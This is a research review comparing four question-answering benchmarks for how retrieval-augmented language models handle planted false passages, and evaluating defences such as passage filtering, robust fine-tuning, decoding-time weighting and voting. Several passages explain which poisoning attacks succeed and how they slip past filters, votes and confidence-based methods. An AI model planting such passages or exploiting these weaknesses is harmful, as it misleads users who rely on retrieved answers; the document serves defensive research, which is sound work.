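The table's accuracy figures for Llama 3 70B with a plain prompt come from the February version. The other columns come from the May version, where Kim and colleagues asked each model every question ten times without a passage. A model "knows" an answer if it was right at least seven times and "doesn't know" it if it was never right. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

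| Benchmark | Accuracy, Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B knows | Llama 3 8B doesn't know | Qwen2.5 14B knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 42% | 20% | 43% |
| BioASQ | 0.66 | 14% | 32% | 29% |
| SQuAD | 0.56 | 6% | 65% | 8% |
| HotpotQA | 0.51 | 7% | 68% | 8% |

Accuracy is highest on the benchmarks whose answers models know best from memory. Memory doesn't explain the five-point gap between SQuAD and HotpotQA, though, which probably comes from how hard the questions are to answer from the passages. SQuAD's questions closely follow the wording of their paragraphs, while HotpotQA's require combining facts from two places.

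BioASQ ranks second even though it is a specialist benchmark, possibly because its questions can be easier to answer from memory than SQuAD's. BioASQ asks about published findings, many of them well known in their field, while many SQuAD questions ask about a detail in one paragraph of an encyclopedia article.

### Why the ranking does not measure resistance

The scoring rewards a model for answering from the substituted passage. A model that answers *Mahogany* every time gets three of the four answers right, while one that switches to *Topaz* when the passage does gets all four. A model that rejects substituted passages would therefore lose the most on the benchmark where it can answer the most questions from memory. For Llama 3 8B, rejecting every substituted passage on such questions would lower its score by about 10 points on TriviaQA (a quarter of 42%) but only 1.5 points on SQuAD.

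Kim and colleagues chose this scoring because they assume that all supplied passages are true and that a contradiction means the model's knowledge is out of date. They acknowledge that this may be a strong assumption in practice.

The benchmarks also differ within the shared protocol. The 100-word passage is cut from the text around the answer, so on HotpotQA it may leave out the other fact that the question needs. Dhara and Sheth's comparison of HotpotQA and SQuAD has the same weakness. On BioASQ, the original passages are PubMed abstracts, but the retrieved passages without the answer come from Wikipedia and are probably easier to recognise as irrelevant than an abstract about a closely related gene. Replacing one name for a gene could also leave a synonym elsewhere in the abstract, which would weaken the falsehood.

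### Errors on known and unknown questions

The May version sorts results by whether the model knew the answer, which gives a better idea of how often false passages succeed. When a model knew the answer and read the substituted passage, it gave the substitute this often under the plain prompt:

| Model | Gave the substituted answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.4% |
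| Mistral 7B | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.0% |

These rates are close to the 58% to 76% in *FIDES*, which also gave models a single altered passage. All four Qwen2.5 models followed the substitution more often than the other models did, and their size made little difference. But the percentages are averages over seven datasets (the four benchmarks, Natural Questions, one set of questions from school textbooks and another about relations between entities), so they can't be used to rank the benchmarks.

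The causes of Llama 3 8B's errors depended on whether it could answer the question without a passage. When it could, its most common error with a substituted passage was to give its own answer instead of the passage's. Many of these answers would count as correct in a robustness test. When it couldn't, it seldom answered from memory if given an original or substituted passage, but under the plain prompt it often picked the wrong words from the passage. Passages without an answer also misled it, particularly on questions it couldn't answer alone.

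A second prompt said that the passage might not help and allowed the model to reply "unknown". With this prompt, Llama 3 8B gave the substituted answer 50.6% of the time, down from 59.1%, even though the prompt didn't mention false passages. But when the passage was irrelevant, models that were allowed to abstain often did so on questions they could answer from memory.

These differences between known and unknown questions affect any comparison of benchmarks. TriviaQA has many questions on which the model's remembered answer conflicts with the passage. SQuAD and HotpotQA have few, so their average scores over all questions mostly reflect how well the model reads.

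### Training that raises reliability and obedience

Kim and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, half of which the model could already answer from memory. Pairing each question with four passages gave 4,000 examples. The models learned to use the answer in the passage if there was one, even a substituted one, to answer from memory when the passage didn't help, and to reply "unknown" when neither helped.

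For comparison, they trained Llama 3 8B on the same number of examples but without substituted passages or retrieved passages that lack the answer. These are the results of the limited training and the full training, in percent of all replies:

| Benchmark | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 68.4 → 69.2 | 2.5 → 18.5 | 29.2 → 12.4 |
| BioASQ | 59.2 → 55.1 | 0.2 → 28.7 | 40.6 → 16.2 |
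| SQuAD | 50.6 → 45.1 | 1.6 → 39.3 | 47.8 → 15.6 |
| HotpotQA | 45.8 → 42.8 | 3.8 → 36.3 | 50.4 → 20.9 |

The full training cut wrong answers by more than half on every benchmark, mostly by replacing them with abstentions. Accuracy did not fall on TriviaQA, which was part of the training, but on the other three it was 3.0 to 5.5 points lower than after the limited training. Apparently the model had learned when to abstain on trivia questions and applied this less well to other kinds.

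The study's main measure gives credit for some of those abstentions. If "Answered" is the share of replies that aren't abstentions, and "Truthful" is the share that are either correct or abstentions, then

Reliability = Answered × Truthful + (1 − Answered) × Accuracy

Reliability equals accuracy for a model that never abstains, and is zero for one that always abstains, because its accuracy is zero. After the full training, reliability was 0.84 on TriviaQA, 0.76 on BioASQ, 0.69 on SQuAD and 0.66 on HotpotQA. Llama 3 70B's accuracy with the plain prompt ranked the benchmarks in the same order.

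This training would be a mistake as a defence against false passages. For questions whose answers Llama 3 8B knew, it raised the rate at which the model gave the substituted answer from 59.1% to 87.8%. RetRobust, an older method that trains on original and irrelevant passages but no substituted ones, lowered the rate to 36.3%. Kim and colleagues describe RetRobust's result as a limited ability to handle contradictions, but someone worried about false passages might prefer it, since the model most often gave its own answer instead.

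### How much of the ranking could be chance

A score from n independent questions has a 95% margin of about

± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the score. The February version has 1,169 BioASQ items, which gives ±2.7 points for a score of 0.66. With the test sizes in the May version, the margin is about one point for TriviaQA and SQuAD and 1.4 for HotpotQA. BioASQ's lead over SQuAD is therefore safe, but its five-point gap to TriviaQA is less certain than it looks.

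The BioASQ items aren't independent, because each pairs a question with one abstract, so a question with several abstracts appears several times. In a pessimistic case, where every question appeared three times and the model always got all three right or all three wrong, there would in effect be only 390 questions, and the margin of error would grow to ±4.7 points. However, each score averages the results of four passages, which makes it steadier than a score based on one answer per item.

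The May version has only 697 BioASQ items, so the 55.1% in the training table has a margin of ±3.7 points even if the items are independent. The 4.1-point loss on BioASQ is only a little larger than that, though both models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise than one between two separate samples. Dhara and Sheth used 200 questions per benchmark, so each of their scores has a margin of six to seven points. The gap they found between HotpotQA and SQuAD is too large for these margins to explain.

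### How much true evidence the retriever finds

A real system has to find true passages before they can compete with a false one. Perçin and colleagues measured how well the same four retrievers found true passages for HotpotQA, in a collection of 5.2 million documents, and for BioASQ, in one of 14.9 million. They altered the questions but not the documents, so their study has no false passages.

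Their measure, Recall@5, is the share of a question's listed relevant documents that appear among the first five results, averaged over all questions. "Padded" questions contain extra information that doesn't help to find the answer, and the last version has typing errors in a quarter of the words:

| Retriever | HotpotQA: clean | Padded | Typing errors | BioASQ: clean | Padded | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
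| BGE (embeddings) | 71.8% | 66.9% | 47.8% | 36.1% | 33.0% | 27.8% |
| Contriever (embeddings) | 60.8% | 59.1% | 39.1% | 34.9% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| BM25, text only | 60.8% | 44.7% | 41.9% | 45.2% | 25.0% | 29.9% |
| BM25, title and text | 58.0% | 47.2% | 37.4% | 39.3% | 25.3% | 29.0% |

With clean questions, recall was 58% to 72% on HotpotQA and 35% to 45% on BioASQ. Recall is the share of relevant documents retrieved, and BioASQ usually lists more of them per question, so its lower recall doesn't necessarily mean that a false passage competes with fewer relevant documents.

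HotpotQA has two gold passages per question, so 58% to 72% means an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of them in the top five. Here is the same calculation for BioASQ's 35% to 45%, with different numbers of relevant documents per question:

| Relevant documents listed | Highest possible Recall@5 | True documents in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| 10 | 50% | 3.5 to 4.5 |

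The 2026 BioASQ data list about ten relevant documents per question, though the older questions in this study may have fewer. If the number is close to five, a false abstract would on average appear alongside more true documents than a false HotpotQA passage does, despite the lower recall. The experts' lists are also incomplete, so some documents counted as misses may be good evidence.

An average can hide questions for which the retriever finds nothing useful. Han and colleagues instead measured the share of questions with at least one hit among the first five passages. On their version of BioASQ, this ranged from 32% for the embedding retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues to 61% for ColBERTv2, the best of seven retrievers. A planted abstract would be most likely to succeed on the 39% of questions for which even ColBERTv2 found no hit, because no true passage in the prompt would state the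 right answer.

HotpotQA has a similar problem with incomplete evidence. The best retriever's recall was 72%, which means it found both gold passages for at most 72% of the questions, and possibly for as few as 44%. For the other questions, the model is missing at least one gold passage, so if a false passage states a final answer, the model doesn't have the full chain of evidence for the correct one.

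Low recall also lowers BioASQ accuracy less than one might expect. Llama 3.1 8B's responses contained the right answer 71% of the time when it received only correct documents and 61% of the time when it received BGE's results, although BGE found only 36% of the listed documents. One good abstract is often enough to answer a question, and the set includes yes/no questions, which a model can guess.

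When questions were padded, the problem on BioASQ was often the generator. With BGE and Llama 3.1 8B, changes in the system's accuracy correlated at 0.35 with changes in accuracy when the generator received only correct documents, and at 0.05 with changes in retrieval. On Natural Questions, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.31. A better retriever alone may therefore help less with biomedical questions than with general ones.

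### What is known about each difference

The table summarizes the main differences between the benchmarks. "One protocol" means a single study measured them the same way, and "inferred" means the comparison combines studies with different methods. A dash means the study didn't include the benchmark.

| Difference | TriviaQA | SQuAD | HotpotQA | BioASQ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers Llama 3 8B knows | 42% | 6% | 7% | 14% | One protocol |
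| Llama 3 70B's accuracy with the four kinds of passage | 71% | 56% | 51% | 66% | One protocol, but not a measure of resistance |
| Change in GPT-4o's accuracy on clean passages when told to report conflicts | −1 point | −2 points | −4 points | −7 points | One protocol, about 150 questions each |
| GPT-4.1's loss from added irrelevant text | – | 6.5 points | 27 points | – | One protocol |
| Share of F1 lost when a tampered retriever hides evidence | 35% | – | 53% | – | One protocol |
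| Recall@5 with clean questions | – | – | 58–72% | 35–45% | One protocol |
| True passages available to oppose a false one | Often several | Usually one | Two, each with part of the answer | Often several | Inferred |
| False answers after corpus poisoning | – | – | 97% with five false texts | 59% with one false text | Inferred, and the attacks are too different to rank |
| Fooled rate after one false passage joins the retrieved ones | 10–37% | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown as a comparison |

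HotpotQA is a reasonable guess for the benchmark that suffers most when evidence is missing, because it does worse than SQuAD or TriviaQA in each direct comparison. The rows from a single protocol mostly cover memory, irrelevant text and missing evidence, and only the last row would show whether HotpotQA also suffers most from false statements.

### An experiment that would compare all four

Recent studies still cover only some of the benchmarks. Jin and colleagues, for example, use 500 questions each from TriviaQA and SQuAD and none from HotpotQA or BioASQ. A proper comparison would need the same kind of falsehood, generator and scoring on all four.

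The dataset by Ju and colleagues would be a good template for the passages. Each record has the original and altered passages, both answers, the type of name replaced and the source benchmark, so an experimenter can run the same question with and without the falsehood and see which answer the model gives. The dataset covers only TriviaQA and SQuAD. For BioASQ, someone with biomedical training would have to choose plausible substitutes and replace every synonym. For HotpotQA, both gold passages would have to stay whole, with separate versions that alter the linking fact, the final fact or both.

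Every question should have a short name as its answer, since yes/no questions would give BioASQ an advantage from guessing. Each model would then answer every question under five conditions:

| In the prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No passage | What the model knows |
| True evidence | Accuracy before corruption |
| Altered evidence only | How often the model adopts an unopposed falsehood |
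| True evidence and an altered copy | How well true evidence protects the answer |
| True evidence and an irrelevant passage of the same length | The effect of extra text alone |

The prompt should say that passages may contain errors and ask for the true answer. The results should separate true answers, planted answers, abstentions and other errors, and people should check a sample from each benchmark. The ten-sample test from Kim and colleagues would divide the questions into known and unknown. If TriviaQA's advantage over SQuAD disappears among known questions, memory explains it; otherwise, something about the questions or passages must be responsible.

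The sample has to be larger than in most existing studies. To detect a difference d between two fooled rates near p, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, each benchmark needs about

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d²

questions that the model answers correctly before corruption. For fooled rates around 30% and a difference of five points, that is about 1,300. BioASQ's 2026 training data contain 1,766 factoid questions, so there would be just enough if the model got three quarters of them right, and only if nearly all of them could be given a convincing false passage. With 500 questions per benchmark, the margin on the difference between two fooled rates would be nearly six points.

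A second stage would add retrieval. The experimenter would plant one altered document per question in each benchmark's collection, cut the collections to the same size and use the same retriever for all. They would have to remove SQuAD questions that make no sense without their paragraph. For each benchmark, they would measure how often the retriever returned the planted document, how many true passages came with it and how often the model then gave the false answer. Repeating this with the full collections would show how much of BioASQ's protection, if it has any, comes from the size of PubMed.

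## Which defences keep answers correct, and on which questions?

Developers can protect a system from false passages in four main ways. They can remove suspicious passages before the generator reads them, train the generator on corrupted passages, adjust its word probabilities as it writes, or have it answer from passages separately and combine the results. Each defence helps in some conditions, but no study shows one that works on all four benchmarks. Filtering passages and voting across separate answers work best when several passages each contain the whole answer, so they suit TriviaQA better than HotpotQA. Methods that fall back on answering without passages should also help most on TriviaQA, because models can answer more of its questions that way. None of the experiments below tested a defence against false passages on SQuAD or BioASQ, so any conclusion about those two is an inference.

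### Filtering passages before generation

The detector that Hong and colleagues trained is one kind of filter. It learned from examples of passages that GPT-4 had altered, while many newer filters look for signs that someone wrote a passage to manipulate the search. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three checks. The retriever returns 50 passages, and then:

1. A second embedding model turns the passages into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into three groups. Only the largest group goes on.
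2. A program compares the first 20 tokens of each passage with the question and discards the passage if they are nearly the same. PoisonedRAG's texts begin with the question, or something close to it, so that the retriever ranks them highly.
3. A language model answers the question from memory and checks each passage against its answer. It discards clear contradictions and keeps any passage it is unsure about.

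The third check is slow, so by default it runs only when the first two disagree. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on 100 questions per benchmark, with five planted passages per question:

| | Natural Questions: correct | Planted answer | HotpotQA: correct | Planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76% | – | 74% | – |
| Attack, no defence | 33% | 67% | 13% | 87% |
| Attack, TrustRAG | 74% | 2% | 57% | 11% |
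| Attack, TRIS | 74% | 3% | 58% | 14% |

TRIS brought accuracy on Natural Questions to within two points of its level without an attack, but on HotpotQA it stayed 16 points below. The gap reflects both the true passages TRIS discards and the false ones it misses. Munir and colleagues think the third check is to blame because it throws out evidence that multi-step questions need. Running all three checks on every HotpotQA question did raise the share of planted answers to 31%, compared with 12% for the first two alone. The clustering step may also contribute, because it removed about 14 of the 50 passages per HotpotQA question in a related test. Losing either gold passage removes a fact needed to reach the answer, whereas a question that needs only one fact can often be answered from another passage.

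Much of this success depends on the attack being crude. The second check alone cut planted answers on Natural Questions from 67% to 4% by catching passages that repeat the question. When the attacker reworded the question, all five planted passages reached the top 50 on HotpotQA, and the second check removed almost none of them. Against this attack, the system with only the first two checks gave the planted answer to 44% of HotpotQA questions and the right answer to 34%. Using the third check on every question raised accuracy to 45% on HotpotQA and from 43% to 61% on Natural Questions, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

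A true passage with one name changed would probably be even harder to catch. It doesn't start with the question, and its vector is close to those of true passages, so only the third check could catch it. That check relies on what the model learned in training. On ten questions about later events, it discarded nothing, which protects true passages but would also let false ones through. It is therefore unlikely to help much on SQuAD or HotpotQA, where models can answer few of the questions without retrieved passages.

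TRIS also needs a long list of search results. With only five passages, its clusters were unreliable and the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Other filters also work less well against better attacks, as TrustRAG did when Chen, Wei and colleagues varied the style of their false passages.

### Training the generator on false passages

Instead of removing false passages, a developer can teach the generator to cope with them. Tu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RbFT*, fine-tuned two models with 3 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They replaced some of the five passages per question with false, irrelevant or unhelpful ones and trained each model on two tasks. In one, the model labels every passage as helpful, unhelpful, irrelevant or false. In the other, it has to give the true answer despite the bad passages. (Kim and colleagues' training rewarded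 the planted answer instead, so it made models more obedient to false passages.)

These are the exact-match scores for Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over the three benchmarks. Without any passages, the untrained model scored 26.5.

| Share of passages replaced by false ones | No defence | RobustRAG | Astute RAG | RbFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 32.1 | 37.6 | 48.4 |
| About 40% | 32.8 | 24.9 | 32.2 | 44.2 |
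| All | 9.0 | 10.1 | 19.6 | 33.8 |

RbFT did best in every row and was the only defence that raised the score with ordinary passages. It added almost no time, because the trained model answers in one step. The paper reports only averages across datasets, so the gain could be much larger on TriviaQA than on HotpotQA.

The last row seems to overstate how well RbFT handles false passages. The trained model scored 33.8 with only false passages and 28.2 with only irrelevant ones, so the false passages must have helped it. Llama 3.2 3B wrote them, and such a small model may have left clues to the true answer. The trained model may also have learned to recognise patterns in Llama's false passages, since the same method produced them for training and testing. In either case, RbFT might do worse against false passages written by a person or a stronger model.

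Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, use a more elaborate method called TRACE. During training, the model answers a question, a stronger model criticises the answer, and a third model decides when the debate should stop. The program collects the right and wrong answers that come up, including cases in which the model switched from one to the other. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. For a wrong answer, the loss at each token is

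L = −log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the wrong answer. The loss is small when p is near zero and grows steeply as p approaches 1. The debate happens only in training, so it doesn't slow down the finished system.

Huang and colleagues took their false passages from ConFiQA, which PFaithBench also uses. On HotpotQA, they used only true passages with distractors. These are exact-match scores for Qwen2.5 7B:

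| Questions and passages | No passage | Ordinary prompt | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, one fact, true | 31.7 | 74.4 | 86.9 |
| ConFiQA, one fact, false | 32.3 | 11.3 | 37.5 |
| ConFiQA, several steps, one false | 25.9 | 13.5 | 47.6 |
| ConFiQA, several steps, more than one false | 25.8 | 8.1 | 39.0 |
| HotpotQA, with distractors | 20.9 | 20.4 | 29.3 |
| ExplainPE (medicine), mostly irrelevant | 64.5 | 62.2 | 69.1 |

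TRACE made the model better at both using true passages and resisting false ones, which is unusual. Some of the gain comes from more complete answers rather than better judgement about sources. Models trained for knowledge conflicts sometimes stopped too early and wrote "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States", which exact match scores as wrong. Removing the part of TRACE that teaches the model to finish its answers lowered the average ConFiQA score by 4.1 points, while removing the debate lowered it by 2.8.

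On HotpotQA, plain fine-tuning on correct answers did slightly better than TRACE with Qwen2.5 7B (30.1 against 29.3) and clearly better with Llama 3.1 8B (33.6 against 31.2). Training a model to judge which source to believe apparently doesn't teach it to find two facts among distractors. None of these defences was tested on BioASQ. The medical result is the closest substitute, but its passages are irrelevant rather than false.

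### Is elaborate training still worth the trouble?

Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Robust RAG* that complex training for robustness gains little as models improve. They compared eight ways to fine-tune a model. Some differ only in which passages they train on, such as the top search result or a random one from the list. Others are more elaborate. RetRobust mixes good, poor and random passages, while RAAT and IRM penalise the model for doing much better with some passages than with others.

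Their best-known figure is the gap between the best and worst of four methods on TriviaQA, which shrank from 14.65% with Llama 2 7B to 4.36% with Llama 3 8B. Both are relative differences, equal to 7.4 and 2.5 points of exact match. Over all eight methods, the gap hardly shrank, from 7.4 to 6.4 points. But this measure can mislead, because the gap also stays wide if an elaborate method does badly. It is more useful to compare training on the top search result with the best of the three elaborate methods:

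| | Llama 2 7B: simple | Llama 2 7B: elaborate | Llama 3 8B: simple | Llama 3 8B: elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.9 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| HotpotQA | 31.8 | 34.4 | 36.7 | 36.1 |

On both benchmarks, the elaborate methods were better for the older model and slightly worse for the newer one. This supports the claim, at least for these two models. Training itself still helped Llama 3 8B, which scored 23.3 on HotpotQA without fine-tuning and 36.0 after training on random search results.

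Later work still reports gains from more complicated methods. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Robustness Live?*, look for the neurons that respond most to relevant and irrelevant passages, then focus training on those neurons and nearby parts of the network. The model learns to write nothing when the passages are uninformative and to pick out the evidence when they are useful. It scored 92.2 on TriviaQA and 52.3 on HotpotQA, compared with 88.6 and 45.4 for an ordinary retrieval system.

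These gains are consistent with Ding and colleagues, who also found large improvements over an untrained model. It is harder to tell whether the method beats simple fine-tuning of the same model, because Lee and colleagues compare it mainly with other robust training methods. The RetRobust model in that comparison is also based on the older Llama 2 13B.

Both studies used ordinary search results, which are mostly true even when they don't help. Training on distractors teaches a model to ignore text that lacks the answer. It can also make the model better at answering from memory. Amiraz and colleagues found that training on hard distractors raised accuracy on TriviaQA questions with no relevant passage. The evidence for special training is stronger for false passages, which do contain an answer, but a wrong one. On ConFiQA's false passages about single facts, TRACE beat plain fine-tuning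 by about 16 points with Qwen2.5 7B and 9 points with Llama 3.1 8B.

Including false passages in the training seems to matter more than the details of the method. When Tu and colleagues left out the labelling task and only trained Llama to give true answers from bad passages, it scored 30.3 when every passage was false, against 33.8 with the full method and 9.0 without special training. RbFT and TRACE used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much the strongest models of 2026 would gain.

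### Weighing the passage against memory

A third kind of defence leaves the model unchanged and intervenes while it writes. At each step, the program calculates the probability of every possible next token y twice, once with the passage and once without. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, combine the two in one formula:

q(y) ∝ p_memory(y)^(1 − τ) · p_passage(y)^τ

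With τ = 0, the model answers from memory, and with τ = 1 it answers as usual. Values above 1 amplify the passage's influence, as AdaCAD does. This helps when the passage corrects the model but hurts when the passage is false, so no fixed value above 1 is safe in both cases.

Their method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), chooses τ separately for each token. If the highest probability in the prediction with the passage is greater than the highest in the prediction without it, τ = 1 + s. Otherwise, τ = 1 − s. The number s lies between 0 and 1 and is larger the more the two predictions differ.

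Suppose that only two names are possible for the author of *The Eagle Has Landed*. From memory, the model gives Jack Higgins 90%. With a false passage, it gives Ken Follett 80%. Memory is more confident, and the difference between the predictions works out at s ≈ 0.40, so τ ≈ 0.60. The odds of Higgins against Follett are then

(90/10)^0.40 × (20/80)^0.60 ≈ 1.04

and Higgins wins by a hair. Now suppose the false passage is more persuasive and raises Follett to 95%. The passage's prediction is now the more confident one, so ARR amplifies it, and the probability of Higgins drops from 5% to about 0.2%. ARR measures confidence, not truth, and a confidently worded falsehood could turn it against the right answer.

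Jiang and colleagues tested ARR with false passages on questions that each model could reliably answer from memory. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA they used only true passages, so those results show the cost of the defence and not its benefit. The table gives exact-match scores without and with ARR:

| Model | False passage, known answer | TriviaQA, true passage | HotpotQA, true passages |
|---|---|---|---|
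| Llama 3 8B | 4.5 → 33.3 | 54.4 → 56.1 | 18.6 → 19.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.3 → 22.5 | 56.5 → 57.7 | 19.5 → 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0 → 15.8 | 39.2 → 44.9 | 29.0 → 30.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.8 → 17.0 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 23.8 → 23.1 |

The accuracy loss on these two benchmarks is small or nil, but Qwen2.5 7B lost 12 points on Natural Questions. The benefit is large in relative terms, but most answers are still wrong. Llama 3 8B got 92% of the same questions right without using the passage, so ARR recovered only about a third of the answers the model could give without it.

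ARR also can't recover answers that the model doesn't have in memory. If every question came with one false passage, and ARR recovered the same third or so of the answers that Llama 3 8B had in memory in Kim and colleagues' test, it would add about 12 points on TriviaQA, 4 on BioASQ and 2 each on HotpotQA and SQuAD. This rough estimate suggests that methods based on memory would help little on HotpotQA and SQuAD with models of this size.

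ARR needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide. A sceptical prompt is a simpler way to use the model's memory. Su and colleagues told models to choose the answer they thought correct if they judged the passage misleading. With one false passage, this generally raised F1 for GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 70B, but it could lower the scores of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, presumably because these weaker models had less knowledge to use.

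### Answering separately and taking a vote

Filters, training and memory all depend on the false passage looking or sounding different from a true one. Voting doesn't need that difference, because if the generator reads each passage alone, a false passage can change only one vote, however persuasive it is.

RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), is the standard method of this kind. Its keyword version works as follows:

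1. The generator answers the question once for each passage, without seeing the others.
2. The system sets aside replies that decline to answer.
3. It extracts keywords from the remaining replies and counts how many replies contain each one.
4. It drops keywords that too few replies contain, and the generator writes a final answer from the rest.

This design allows a guarantee called certified robustness. For a given question and limit on the number of corrupted passages, one can work out whether the answer stays good no matter what the attacker writes.

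A simple majority vote shows how such a guarantee works. Suppose the system reads ten passages separately. Seven replies give the true answer, two give the same false answer and one is an abstention. The true answer leads by 7 − 2 = 5. An attacker does the most damage by altering a passage that supported the true answer so that it supports the false one, which takes one vote from the first and adds one to the second. Each alteration therefore shrinks the lead by at most 2, and after r alterations

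lead ≥ 5 − 2r

| Altered passages | Votes for the true answer | Votes for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

The true answer stays ahead after any two alterations, but three can defeat it. More generally, the true answer still wins after r alterations as long as 2r is smaller than its original lead. A planted passage also counts as an alteration because it replaces one of the original ten.

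The guarantee covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it has limits. It protects whichever answer was ahead before the attack, even if that answer is a mistake repeated in seven passages. The program must also count "Higgins" and "Jack Higgins" as one answer. And PoisonedRAG's five planted texts would defeat a vote among ten passages, since at most five true votes could remain and six would be needed to win.

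#### Why isolation is a problem on HotpotQA

On HotpotQA, there may be no votes for the correct answer. In the question about Buddy Hield's team, neither gold passage mentions both the award and the team, so a careful model that reads them separately should decline to answer both times. If a planted passage states that the MVP plays for the Boston Celtics, that false answer wins with the only vote.

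RobustRAG's keywords can repair some of this damage. One reply might contribute "Buddy Hield" and another "Sacramento Kings", which the generator could then combine. But each of these keywords comes from only one reply, and the system drops keywords that appear in too few replies. A stricter threshold keeps out more falsehoods but also removes more of the keywords needed to answer questions that combine passages. Many HotpotQA questions have a shortcut that needs only one passage, as the two 2019 studies showed, and isolating passages doesn't harm these questions.

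The measured loss varies widely. In the main experiment by Munir and colleagues, a simplified version of RobustRAG got only 5% accuracy on HotpotQA and gave the planted answer 1% of the time. When they repeated the test with 30 questions, the same setting reached 53% accuracy, and a better threshold reached 67% while giving the planted answer 3% of the time. They could not explain the discrepancy and base no claim on the 5% figure, so it is not proof that isolation ruins accuracy on multi-step questions.

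#### Why few relevant passages weaken the vote

BioASQ questions usually need only one good abstract, so isolation is less of a problem there. The weak point is the number of votes. The table shows how many changes a vote among ten passages survives if none of them supports a false answer at first and the passages without the true answer produce no vote:

| Votes for the true answer | Alterations of true passages | Planted passages that replace only passages without a vote |
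|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A popular TriviaQA fact may get many votes, but a SQuAD question often has only the last row's single vote, which guarantees nothing.

On BioASQ, the number of true abstracts retrieved varies by question. When a question has ten relevant documents, the first five results may include about four true abstracts, which can outvote one planted abstract. But even the best retriever found nothing relevant for 39% of questions, and on those a planted abstract could determine the answer because no true abstract would contradict it. Reading more passages helps only if more true abstracts exist and the retriever finds them.

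Different names for the same biomedical entity can also split the vote, for example "CaM kinase II" and "CAMK2". Yes/no questions avoid this problem. A simple vote does not suit list questions well, because each name may come from a different abstract, and summary questions have no single answer to count.

### Combining passages as vectors

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, try to get the protection of a vote without a separate answer for each passage. In the standard setting, the retriever returns eight passages, and the system does the following:

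1. It forms all 56 possible groups of three passages.
2. It joins the three passages' vectors into one long vector per group and measures the angle between every two groups.
3. It looks for the most central group, meaning the one that has more than half of all groups within the smallest angle.
4. It averages the vectors of that group's three passages, with more weight for those closer to the question, and gives the result to the generator instead of text. For closed models such as GPT-5 mini, a Llama model first turns the average back into text.

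The idea is that clean groups are in the majority. With K passages, groups of n and ε false passages, this requires

C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages out of K. If one of the eight passages is false, 35 of the 56 groups contain only true ones. If two are false, only 20 do, which is less than half. The standard setting therefore covers one false passage. Tan and colleagues describe their main tests as 20% poisoned, but 20% of eight, rounded down, is also just one.

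What PRA-RAG guarantees is weaker than what a vote guarantees. Its theorem limits how far false passages can move the central group's vector:

d ≤ 3R

Here d is the angle between the vectors chosen with and without the false passages, and R is the radius around the chosen group, enlarged to allow for the false passages. With Mistral 7B on HotpotQA, the average limit was 1.33 radians, or about 76 degrees. Vectors at 90 degrees have no similarity, so the limit allows a very large change and doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same.

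Tan and colleagues also have to assume that groups with a false passage are clearly separated from clean ones to conclude that the chosen group is clean. This is plausible for texts written to attract the retriever, but it could easily fail for a true passage with one name swapped, because its vector is nearly the same as the original's. If such a passage gets into the central group, it may even get more weight than the true passages, because planted passages tend to match the question closely.

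These are the HotpotQA results with one PoisonedRAG text among eight passages:

| Defence | Mistral 7B: clean | Correct under attack | Planted answer | Vicuna 7B: clean | Correct under attack | Planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 17% | 48% | 55% | 23% | 43% |
| RobustRAG | 57% | 56% | 24% | 44% | 31% | 10% |
| TrustRAG | 50% | 45% | 10% | 36% | 30% | 7% |
| PRA-RAG | 49% | 37% | 3% | 50% | 49% | 0% |

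PRA-RAG gave the fewest planted answers with both models. With Vicuna it was also much more accurate than RobustRAG, but with Mistral its accuracy under attack was 19 points lower. PRA-RAG's accuracy on clean passages is uncertain, because the paper reports 49% for Mistral in one table and 38% in another. RobustRAG lost 11 points on clean passages with Vicuna and none with Mistral, so the harm from isolation seems to depend a good deal on the model.

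Reading three passages together should suit HotpotQA better than reading one at a time, but the group PRA-RAG selects can easily miss one of the two gold passages a question needs. Eight passages form 56 possible groups of three, and only 6 of those contain both gold passages. If a question needs only one fact and four of the eight passages contain it, 52 of the 56 groups include at least one of those four. These counts are not success rates, because PRA-RAG doesn't choose its group at random.

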